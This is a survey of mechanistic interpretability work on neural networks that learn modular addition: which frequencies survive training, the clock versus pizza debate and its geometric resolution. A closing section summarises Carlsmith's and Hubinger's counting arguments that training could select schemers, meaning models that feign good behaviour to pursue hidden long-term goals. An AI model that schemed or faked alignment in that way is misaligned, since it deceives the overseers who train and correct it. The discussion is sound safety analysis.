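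They also changed the starting embedding directly, which is better evidence of cause and effect. A frequency remained in nearly every run when they made its signal much larger than the average, and rarely remained when they made it much smaller. In another test, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and reduced all the others to nearly zero. The stronger of the two always remained. The weaker one remained more often when its signal was larger, but sometimes a frequency that had started near zero grew back.

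Frequencies whose signals shrank least in the first four steps were also more likely to remain. A simple classifier that combined the initial signal with this early change predicted which frequencies would remain with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies remain, a classifier that always predicts "vanishes" is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two classes, the result adds little to the correlation.

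The initial embedding therefore affects which frequencies the network is likely to learn but does not determine them, since the same embedding led to different frequencies when the other random choices changed. Because the hidden-layer weights and the data split changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The frequencies also affect one another. Ding and colleagues first trained a network normally to see which frequencies ended up strongest. They then returned to the initial embedding, removed every frequency except the two that had ended up strongest, and trained again. The network reached a loss of about 0.0000001 with those two alone. When they instead kept two frequencies chosen at random, the network did less well and ended up with at least three. When they kept only the strongest frequency, it ended up with four.

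### How a hidden unit settles on one frequency

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the selection from the training equations of a simpler network, with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer. Wang and colleagues note that He and colleagues explained the competition between frequencies earlier in 2026, but described the weights as waves from the outset, whereas they start from the training data. Adding a fixed a shifts every b by the same number of places, and waves are the patterns that every such shift preserves, apart from a change of phase. If the initial weights are small, the training equations therefore split into a separate set for each frequency in each hidden unit.

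Let U, V and W be the strengths of one frequency in a unit's weights for a, its weights for b and its output weights. Leaving out the phases, the equation for U is

rate of change of U = C·V·W − λU

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The equations for V and W have the same form. Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. Suppose that the three strengths are equal, C is 1 and there is no weight decay:

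| Time | Frequency that starts at 0.020 | Frequency that starts at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 45 | 0.200 | 0.046 |
| 49 | 1.000 | 0.057 |

The frequency with a one-third advantage at the start is almost 18 times as strong at the end. As it grows, its phases move toward Gromov's condition.

With weight decay, a frequency in this simplified case grows only if its initial strength is above λ/C. If no frequency in a unit passes this threshold, all the unit's weights shrink toward zero. Wang and colleagues observed this in networks trained with 10% incorrect labels, where most units faded and a few with a clearly dominant frequency grew.

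| Weight decay | Result with 10% incorrect labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the incorrect ones; 0% on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training labels and generalizes |
| 0.0005 | Generalizes and ignores the incorrect labels |
| 0.001 | Does not converge |

The derivation applies to the early part of training and assumes an activation function that is smooth near zero, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires small initial weights, which is a real restriction. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) find in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* that, in a learning problem closely related to modular addition, a network with large initial weights spends most of its training shrinking its initial output.

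Within these limits, the equations provide a second explanation of why one-hot networks with one hidden layer use nearly all the frequencies. Each hidden unit's initial weights determine its frequency, independently of the other units. If each of 256 units had one of 48 frequencies at random, only about 0.2 frequencies would be unused on average.

This may also explain why a trainable embedding reduces the count. All the hidden units then take their input from the same embedding, so they can no longer settle independently, and a frequency that fades from the embedding is lost to every unit. But this is a conjecture, and it does not obviously explain why adding hidden layers has a similar effect.

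### The shape of the waves

The setup also seems to affect the form of the weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained one-hot networks with 256 ReLU units on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. Across 15 seeds, the units' frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48, as expected if each unit settled on a frequency independently. The phases closely followed Gromov's condition, but the input weights were nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines.

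Swaroop suggests that the activation function is responsible and supports this with hand-built networks. With 128 ReLU units, square-wave input weights gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 74.8% for cosines. With 128 squaring units, cosines did better, at 99.97% compared with 98.6% for square waves.

Morwani and colleagues found similar evidence in their trained networks. In their ReLU networks, 90% of the power was at the main frequency, which is between the values for an ideal square wave (about 81%) and a cosine (100%). Their networks with squaring units had almost pure cosines. But the two kinds of network also had different weight penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

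Swaroop's networks also show that networks with similar features can give different answers. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks answered only 0.40% of the held-out pairs correctly. Swaroop then kept each unit's main frequency and phases but replaced its input weights with ideal square waves and its output weights with ideal cosine waves. This raised the average accuracy to 95.8%. The networks had learned most of what they needed for the general procedure, but the rest of their weights led to wrong answers.

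### The same structure without a neural network

All these results come from neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the waves could be a by-product of that method. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested a method that has neither layers nor gradient descent. It builds on a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

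1. Solve directly for the kernel machine that fits all the training pairs exactly.
2. Measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in each input coordinate, and collect the results in a table called the feature matrix.
3. Use the feature matrix to rescale the inputs, so that influential combinations of coordinates count for more in the next round.

With p = 61, the training error was zero in every round, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. During those eight rounds, the feature matrix changed steadily. In the part that links a to b, the entries became equal along diagonals, so that each entry depended only on the difference between the two numbers (a circulant matrix) or only on their sum (a Hankel matrix). Both kinds of matrix act on each frequency separately. Networks with squaring units developed the same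 pattern in their input weights.

The pattern helps even when its values are random. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random matrix of this form, and an ordinary kernel machine, which cannot learn features, then solved the task and outperformed the Recursive Feature Machine. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, neural networks given the transformed inputs reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes, while networks given the usual inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

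A random matrix of this kind generally contains all the frequencies in random proportions. A method can therefore solve the task without narrowing the frequencies down to a few, which fits the finding that the number of frequencies depends on the setup.

There is less evidence that the Recursive Feature Machine then uses the clock algorithm. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine can be equivalent to that algorithm, but only for a version they constructed, which has a separate, fixed feature matrix for each candidate answer and trains on every pair. The Recursive Feature Machine learns one matrix for all answers from part of the data. This matrix indicates that the machine relies on the same periodic structure as a neural network, but not that it follows the same steps.

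That structure most likely comes from the task itself. If a increases by 1, the answer moves one place round the circle, whatever the numbers are. Wang and colleagues derive the waves from this regularity, and the kernel method finds them without a neural network. But the clock and the pizza both use waves, so the regularity does not determine which of the two algorithms a network learns.

### Seed and setup compared

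The table sorts the findings by what seems to decide each property. "Neither" means the property recurred across the seeds and setups the researchers compared.

| Property | Decided by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which few frequencies remain | Seed | Five different sets in five networks (Nanda and colleagues); initial signal correlates at 0.85 with the share of runs in which a frequency remains (Ding and colleagues) |
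| Which frequency a hidden unit settles on | Seed | Derivation for one-hot networks with small initial weights (Wang and colleagues) |
| Which representations of S₅ appear | Seed, and probably setup | Different sets across 50 seeds (Chughtai and colleagues); all but the trivial one at the maximum margin in wide networks (Morwani and colleagues) |
| How many frequencies remain | Mostly setup | Trainable embedding and depth (McCracken and colleagues); embedding size and weight decay (Ding and colleagues) |
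| Shape of the waves | Setup, probably the activation function | Trained ReLU networks and networks built by hand (Swaroop) |
| Scores that separate clock from pizza | Setup, with a wide spread between seeds | Attention rate and width (Zhong and colleagues); repeated runs with fixed settings (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| Whether the network generalizes | Mostly setup | Weight decay and the share of pairs used for training (Nanda and colleagues); weight decay with incorrect labels (Wang and colleagues) |
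| Periodic structure | Neither, apart from the unexplained non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues found | Networks with squaring units (Morwani and colleagues); a method without a neural network (Mallinar and colleagues) |
| Gromov's phase condition | Neither, in perceptrons with one hidden layer | Squaring units (Gromov); ReLU units across 15 seeds (Swaroop) |

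## 2024 to 2026: the case that clock and pizza are one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer of a pizza network on every input and confirmed that it doubles the midpoint's angle, but they did not explain how hundreds of ReLUs add up to such a regular result. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, and their explanation also made the pizza look more like the clock. In 2025, a second team argued in two papers that the networks called clocks and pizzas run the same algorithm.

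### A hidden layer that approximates an integral

Yip and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention and 512 hidden units to add modulo 59. In their main network, the input to most hidden units was close to a wave of a single frequency, and so were the weights from the unit to the candidate answers. The two waves had the same frequency, but the phase of the output wave was twice that of the input wave. With w = 2πk/p as before, a unit with phase φ therefore adds this to the logit of c:

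ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

The pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| multiplies the contributions of all units with the same frequency equally, so it does not affect how they combine.

The units' phases covered the circle fairly evenly. With one unit for every possible phase, the sum would become an integral with an exact value (φ runs from −π to π):

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

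The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. It appears because the ReLU cuts off its input wave at zero, which creates new frequencies. The output is the sum of a constant, the original wave at half strength, a wave of twice the frequency and weaker waves of higher frequencies. Since the output weights have doubled phases, only the wave of twice the frequency adds up across the units, and the rest cancels out.

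A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral the way a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each unit supplies one rectangle. The unit's phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and the height is the curve's value at that phase. At frequency 12, neighboring phases were 0.054 radians apart on average, which gives about 116 rectangles.

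Yip and colleagues used this picture to calculate an upper limit on the error without running the network on every pair:

1. Sort the units by phase and draw their rectangles.
2. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at any point the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the unit's phase.
3. Add up these largest possible differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

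The limit on the slope is the same for every a, b and c, so one calculation covers them all. It applies to the |x| half of each ReLU, which produces the doubling, because the x half cancels in the integral.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

These errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. The guarantees are below 100% but far above the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the errors of neighboring rectangles cancel.

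They trained 150 more networks with other seeds. In 100 of the 151, every unit's input and output waves had the same main frequency. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of these (82%) the actual errors were below 10%. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but a third of the 151 failed the first check.

### Why a pizza can have the logits of a clock

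The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the main network's logits and the pizza formula for 86%, which seemed to contradict the whole analysis. With constant attention, the network cannot multiply the two inputs before the hidden layer, so it should not resemble a clock.

Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker wave in the units' input. In about 84% of the units, this wave had twice the main frequency. It adds a term to the logits that is proportional to

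−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the term from Model A's accompanying circles, which helps where the pizza is weak. If it is 0.3 times as strong as the main term, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) varies between 0.3 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1, and the clock formula accounts for about 97% of the variation. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the |x| half of the ReLUs, the pizza formula became the better fit, at 99% compared with 85% for the clock.

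A good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock algorithm. A pizza with doubled waves could reach even the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for their main network. Yip and colleagues still treat clock and pizza as different algorithms. They found that two different hidden layers can produce almost the same logits.

### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

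McCracken and colleagues start from the individual hidden unit, or neuron. They call a neuron simple if its input before the ReLU has the form

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

and its weight toward candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). These are Gromov's weights with a ReLU in place of the square. McCracken and colleagues claim that such neurons make up the first hidden layer of perceptrons, pizzas and clocks alike.

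Neurons with different frequencies can be compared by listing the numbers in a different order for each frequency. For a neuron of frequency k and a prime modulus p, the step size d is the number for which k × d = 1 (mod p). If p = 59 and k = 15, the step size is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60. Adding 4 to a number moves it 60/59 of a turn round the neuron's circle, which leaves it 1/59 of a turn from where it started. The nearest neighbors of 0 on this circle are therefore 4 and 55, followed by 8 and 51. When the numbers are listed in steps of 4, the neuron's values trace a wave of frequency 1.

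Here is the wave in a for a neuron of frequency 15 that peaks at 0:

| a | 0 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 4 from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| Value | 1 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.735 | 0.080 | −0.027 |

In Zhong and colleagues' Model A, which has a circle of frequency 15 (equivalent to 44), McCracken and colleagues found that a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, but not to a + 1. The wave at this frequency is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, namely 0 and the 14 numbers on either side of it in steps of 4. McCracken and colleagues call any such run of numbers, a fixed step apart, an approximate coset.

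The name refers to the exact cosets in the work on reorderings. With p = 66 and frequency 11, adding 6 to a number moves it exactly one full turn, since 11 × 6 = 66, so the neuron responds identically to numbers that differ by 6. The modulus 67 is prime and has no useful exact cosets, but with p = 67 these numbers land 1/67 of a turn apart, and the neuron responds to them almost identically.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

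The Chinese Remainder Theorem makes it possible to identify a whole number from several remainders. Every number from 0 to 90 has its own combination of remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two have no common factor other than 1. For example, a remainder of 3 modulo 7 limits the number to 3, 10, 17, 24, ..., and a remainder of 10 modulo 13 limits it to 10, 23, 36, .... The only number from 0 to 90 in both lists is 10.

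McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks do this approximately. Their template has three parts:

1. The network has several frequencies, chosen more or less at random, whose number grows with the logarithm of p.
2. For each frequency, it has neurons that follow waves of that frequency.
3. The neurons' phases are such that they pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

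The final weights add up the results, and the correct answer stands out where the sets overlap.

Model A's three main frequencies, 15, 17 and 3, have step sizes of 4, 7 and 20. If we ignore the pizza's factor, 29 candidates have a positive score at frequency 15. Of these, 17 are also positive at frequency 17, and nine are positive at all three frequencies. In the exact theorem, the overlap contains only the answer. Here the heights of the waves have to decide among the remaining nine:

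| Distance from the correct answer | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.575 | 0.289 | 1.858 |
| 20 | 0.862 | 0.080 | 0.994 | 1.936 |
| 24 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.185 | 1.850 |

Each distance stands for two candidates, one on either side. The other two of the nine are 3 places away and total only 1.3.

The logarithm comes from the theorem described earlier, in which the number of random frequencies needed for a given lead grows with the logarithm of p. The exact version has a similar limit, because p cannot have more than log₂ p prime factors. McCracken and colleagues' proof is partly heuristic. It replaces each wave with a parabola near its peak and assumes that all frequencies contribute equally, so the formula is better read as an estimate than a guarantee.

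Among 100,000 perceptrons trained with p = 91, those that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have also learned frequencies 1 and 4. This fits the idea of overlapping sets: closely related frequencies favor some of the same wrong candidates, so a network gains less from having both.

### How well the simple neuron fits

To test the model, McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to each neuron's input, replaced the input with the fitted waves and checked whether the network stayed at 100% accuracy. They tried ten learning rates with a range of weight decays and trained ten networks per combination, each with a new seed and a new data split. For most combinations, all ten networks stayed at 100% accuracy after the replacement.

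Sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough in every hidden layer of perceptrons with one to four hidden layers, but only in the first hidden layer of transformers. Later transformer layers also contained waves in a + b, which the researchers call second-order because they correspond to products of the input waves.

McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks of each architecture at each of four widths from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and found that a single wave fitted the neurons better as width increased. The narrower networks had visible secondary frequencies. Yip and colleagues' results indicate that these are not always negligible, because in a network of 512 units they changed which formula fitted the logits.

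These tests are strong evidence about the first hidden layer because they compare many seeds and settings and check whether the fitted waves work in place of the real ones. If attention had multiplied the inputs before they reached that layer, as the clock seems to require, first-order waves would not have worked there.

### The disc and the torus

A simple neuron's two phases are free to vary. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied what the phases of many neurons imply for the whole layer. They took all the neurons with the same frequency and used their inputs before the ReLU as coordinates, so each pair (a, b) becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. With p = 59, there are 3,481 points, which together form a shape.

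If every neuron has the same phase for a as for b, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) · cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) · sin φ

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint of a and b. The neurons receive no other information about the inputs, so the points lie on a flat disc, the pizza, however many neurons there are.

If the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in different combinations. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding cos(wa) to cos(wb) and sin(wa) to sin(wb) flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the torus and the disc are the only two cases if the neurons are simple and the phases for a and b have the same distribution.

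In the form of the clock they consider, attention would have to pass the hidden layer the point at angle w(a+b), so all pairs with the same sum would map to the same point on a single circle. They conclude from this that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in trained networks.

The difference between the two shapes also affects the logits. Write the phases as φ + δ and φ − δ, so that δ is half the difference between them. The neuron's input becomes

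2 · cos(w(a−b)/2 + δ) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

All the neurons are weak on the same pairs when δ = 0, but when δ takes many different values across neurons, they are weak on different pairs and the dependence on a − b averages out. Yip and colleagues' integral then gives a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's formula. A torus network can therefore have a clock's logits without multiplying coordinates before the hidden layer.

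### The evidence for the disc

The most direct evidence comes from the two networks that started the dispute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B and analyzed one frequency in each, 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' input. Model B, the supposed clock, has a pizza's disc in its hidden layer. Its neurons were also most active when a was close to b and became less active as the two moved apart. By contrast, a perceptron that joins its two embeddings end to end needed four directions, each with about 25% of the variation, which is the pattern expected of a torus.

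They then compared four architectures: perceptrons that add the embeddings, perceptrons that join them, and transformers with constant and with ordinary attention. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. The pairs lay exactly on the line in the perceptrons that add the embeddings, clustered around it in both kinds of transformer, and were scattered widely in the perceptrons that join the embeddings.

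The paper's main text can be read as saying that this comparison used 703 networks in total. According to two appendices, the researchers trained 703 networks of each architecture, which would make 2,812. The appendices are probably right, since they are more explicit. However, one gives the width of the hidden layer as 1,024 neurons and the other as 512.

For deeper networks, the researchers counted the holes in the shape formed at each layer, using 100 seeds for each model with one, two or three hidden layers. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. In the first layer, adding perceptrons and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, and joining perceptrons formed toruses. From the second layer onward, the shapes were discs or circles.

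The method sometimes found a disc in the logits where the researchers expected a circle. In every case they checked by hand, there was a hole too small for the method to detect. The hole matters because the ideal pizza formula gives a filled disc, while the clock formula gives a circle. For the adding perceptrons and the transformers, the researchers describe a shape between the two, a ring with some thickness. Yip and colleagues' doubled waves would produce such a ring because they keep the factor in front of the wave from falling to zero.

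### What still separates the two kinds of attention

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two scores from 2023, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. They compared the scores' distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

| Architectures compared | Pairs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
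|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Joining and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Joining and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Adding and joining | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of attention are the most similar pair in every column, but they are not the same. The paper's table labels the value of 0.775 a "very strong difference", while the text beside it describes the two as very close under all metrics. The text also says, based on the other values, that the transformers are far from vector addition, although the paper's main argument is that they learn the vector-addition disc.

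The discrepancy measures how easily one can separate two distributions, so a small but consistent difference can give a large value. Its scale also depends on a setting that the researchers chose from the data for each comparison, which makes values in different columns hard to compare. The table shows that the type of attention affects the scores, but not that the scores reflect two algorithms.

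Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think that the scores detect only whether the phases for a and b differ. This explanation fits the two kinds of perceptron, which are at opposite extremes on both scores, but it fits Model B less well. If equal phases produce both a disc and a gradient symmetricity near 1, then Model B, which has a disc, should score near 1, but Zhong and colleagues measured 33%. Either the frequencies that the researchers did not plot behave differently, or the score is affected by something else that attention does.

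One candidate is in the paper's appendix. In transformers with ordinary attention, a few neurons in the first hidden layer combine the simple form with a second-order wave. The researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to supply all the neurons with products. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, states in its abstract that both architectures contain both motifs, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. This is milder than the claim that clocks do not occur.

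The training settings also differed from those of 2023. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and processed the whole training set at every step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used weight penalties of 0.000025 for ordinary attention and 0.000001 for constant attention, and trained on 90% of the data in batches of 59 pairs. Their penalties are not on quite the same scale as the 2023 weight decay, because the optimizers apply them differently, but the gap is large. Since weight decay affects how many frequencies survive, it could also affect how much a network relies on attention. The analysis of Models A and B avoids this problem, but it covers only two networks.

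Another limitation is that the comparison of phases can't test the simple neuron model, because it assumes that model. Real activations were too noisy to fit waves to directly, so the researchers assumed that the neurons were simple and read the phases from their strongest responses. The argument relies on McCracken and colleagues' fits to test the model.

Models A and B have circular embeddings, but about two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy did not. McCracken and colleagues' width experiment probably includes some networks without circular embeddings, because they selected networks by accuracy and not by the shape of the embedding, but they do not report results for these networks separately. They did examine one unusual component, small groups of neurons that mix several related frequencies. In a network with two such groups of four neurons each,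 deleting either group hardly changed the accuracy.

### Which clock does not occur

Whether the clock occurs depends on how it is defined. In the version Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use, the angles have already been added by the end of attention. In the version Nanda and colleagues described earlier, attention computes only some of the products, and hidden units such as ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) approximate the rest. Apart from the constant, the input to this unit is a simple neuron with equal phases, so the original account of the clock already included a neuron that belongs on the disc. The new results are strong evidence against a clock that completes the addition in the attention layer. They are much weaker evidence against a network whose hidden layer turns first-order waves into a wave in a + b, a description that also fits the pizza.

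Perceptrons that join their embeddings complicate the case for a single algorithm. Their torus keeps apart pairs of nearly opposite inputs that a disc merges, their neurons are about equally active for all inputs, and their logits come closest to the clock's circle. Zhong and colleagues had used this difference in dependence on a − b to tell a pizza from a clock. The difference remains, but it now separates networks that join their embeddings from networks that add them, and it depends much more on the architecture than on the seed.

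Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one class because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. That criterion alone is too broad, since keeping only cos(wa) and sin(wa) is also a linear projection of the torus, and the resulting circle contains no information about b. The two kinds of network share more specific features: neurons of the simple form, Gromov's phase condition, and a ReLU that creates the wave in a + b.

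### When a shared template is a discovery

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza circuits may differ considerably in detail and still carry out one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the transformers do not even differ in the way that Zhong and colleagues described. The second claim is more informative because it is easier to refute. A single clear case of a transformer whose attention outputs the sum of the angles would refute the second claim but not the first.

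One objection to the first claim is that the template is too coarse. An approximate coset can be any run of three to p numbers spaced a fixed step apart. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets. Researchers had known since 2022 that the neurons follow sine waves, so saying that they activate on approximate cosets adds nothing.

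The template is also compatible with two different results on composite moduli, so it did not predict either. With p = 66, the networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence for the template. With p = 91, 100,000 networks showed no such preference, which they call strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Each reading is reasonable by itself.

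The template does not strictly require a logarithmic number of frequencies either. Perceptrons with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer use about p/2 frequencies, far more than log p. McCracken and colleagues still present the solutions found by Gromov and by Morwani and colleagues as consistent with the template, and they limit the logarithmic count to networks with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer.

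The template does exclude some networks, however. One is the network that Morwani and colleagues constructed without concentrating the weights on a few frequencies, though training does not seem to produce such a network. The template would also exclude a network whose neurons followed waves but whose phases did not line up at the correct answer, or one that got its answers from neurons that respond to unrelated sets of numbers. These conditions can be tested, and the fits across layers and settings tested some of them. The discovery is in those measurements, especially the finding that first-order waves suffice in the first hidden layer even with ordinary attention. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is a helpful way to describe that discovery.

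Both papers have passed peer review. ML Anthology's list of co-author Jonathan Love's publications gives NeurIPS 2025 for the first and ICLR 2026 for the second. But the papers share five authors, so neither independently confirms the other. Yip and colleagues, working independently, support the account of how ReLUs create the wave in a + b, but they don't endorse the conclusion that clock and pizza are the same.

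Repeating an experiment from 2023 would test that conclusion more directly. When only one circle was left in the embedding, Model A's accuracy depended on a − b and Model B's did not. If both networks have the same disc, something after it or alongside it must account for the difference. Neither paper reports repeating the experiment on many seeds, with the 2023 settings and both kinds of attention.

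## The counting argument for scheming and its premise about training data

Clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every input, but researchers disagree about how different their methods are. A similar issue arises in the debate about scheming AI. Training rewards a model for its outputs, so two models could earn the same reward for different reasons. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether ordinary training might therefore produce a schemer. One of the main arguments he examines is the counting argument.

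### The argument step by step

Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that each reward covers. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would do well:

- a training saint wants what the developers reward, gold coins in this episode;
- a misgeneralized model wants something else, but pursuing it nearly always brings in coins;
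- a reward seeker wants the reward itself;
- a schemer wants something beyond the episode and collects coins because doing well now will help it later.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
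4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works, for instance that playing along protects the model's goal from further training. The argument also takes as given that training eliminates every model with a low reward. Carlsmith contrasts the counting argument with a cruder one, that building a car must be hard because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. The cruder argument leaves out how strongly the builders select among the arrangements.

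The counting argument depends on the premise that good performance in training does not determine what a model computes internally or what it aims at. This premise concerns both mechanism and behavior on new inputs, so a difference in weights alone would not matter. A schemer differs from a training saint in mechanism because it collects the coins for another reason, and it would also behave differently once it had a good opportunity to pursue its own goal.

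### The strict and the hazy version

Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument, and he is not sure how to make sense of it. The most natural reading is that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, is equally likely to select any of the models counted. But some of the four kinds of model may earn more reward, or training may have an inductive bias toward them, meaning a tendency to favor them that doesn't come from the data. In the modular addition networks, weight decay creates such a bias.

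He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well choose a Mexican one. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste should perhaps spread the probability over types of food rather than over restaurants.

In a second example, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like, a ratio he made up. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio. He understands, from an informal conversation, that a model with more than a trillion parameters might go through over a million steps.

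Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a strong reason why training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming more plausible than a hypothesis that depends on a single odd goal. For example, Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the hypothesis that a model games its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises.

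Some argument of this kind accounts for "a decent portion" of his credence that training selects schemers, though he doesn't quantify it. He calls the hazy version unprincipled and informal, and worries that it may appeal to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

### Hubinger's count of models

Carlsmith credits earlier versions of the argument to Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk transcript, Hubinger (2022) counts whole models rather than goals. He compares three classes of model that all fully understand what the developers want and behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has exactly the intended goal built in, and he counts essentially one of these. A corrigibly aligned model wants to find out what the developers want and do it, and there are several ways to do this. A deceptively aligned model,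 his term for a schemer, can have any long-term goal, so he counts a huge number of these.

Hubinger then restates the count in terms of simplicity. He imagines a model as made up of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions and a goal. All three classes need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. For the aligned classes, that amount grows with the complexity of what the developers want. A deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. It does need extra reasoning to work out that it should pretend to be aligned, so pressure for speed would count against it, but Hubinger doubts that developers can realistically apply much of that pressure.

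Carlsmith treats the two arguments separately, because even if schemers are more numerous, it doesn't follow that any particular schemer is simpler than a non-schemer. He also suspects that any advantage schemers have in simplicity is tiny. All the models must already represent what the developers want, so a goal only has to point to an existing concept. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, a typical non-schemer's goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest schemer's, in a model with a trillion parameters.

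Hubinger's argument does not require training runs to differ. He gives the example of a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. Color and shape predict the labels equally well, so the data does not determine which one the network should use. When researchers then swap the colors, they find that the network has learned color every time. Data can therefore be consistent with two results even if every run produces the same one, because the inductive bias of training determines which one the network learns.

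### Path dependence and grokking

Hubinger considers two accounts of how that bias works. With high path dependence, training runs on the same data can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns along the way. With low path dependence, similar runs all produce essentially the same simple solution.

His evidence for high path dependence includes fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model. The runs used the same data, but the resulting models sometimes generalized very differently. He also cites reinforcement learning, where the same setup may succeed in one run and fail in the next.

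He cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence. Whatever the network learns during the long delay, it eventually arrives at the exact solution, so he concludes that the algorithm it reaches is overdetermined. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent is about as likely to reach a given model as random sampling from the initial distribution of weights is, when only samples that perform well are counted. He leans slightly toward low path dependence.

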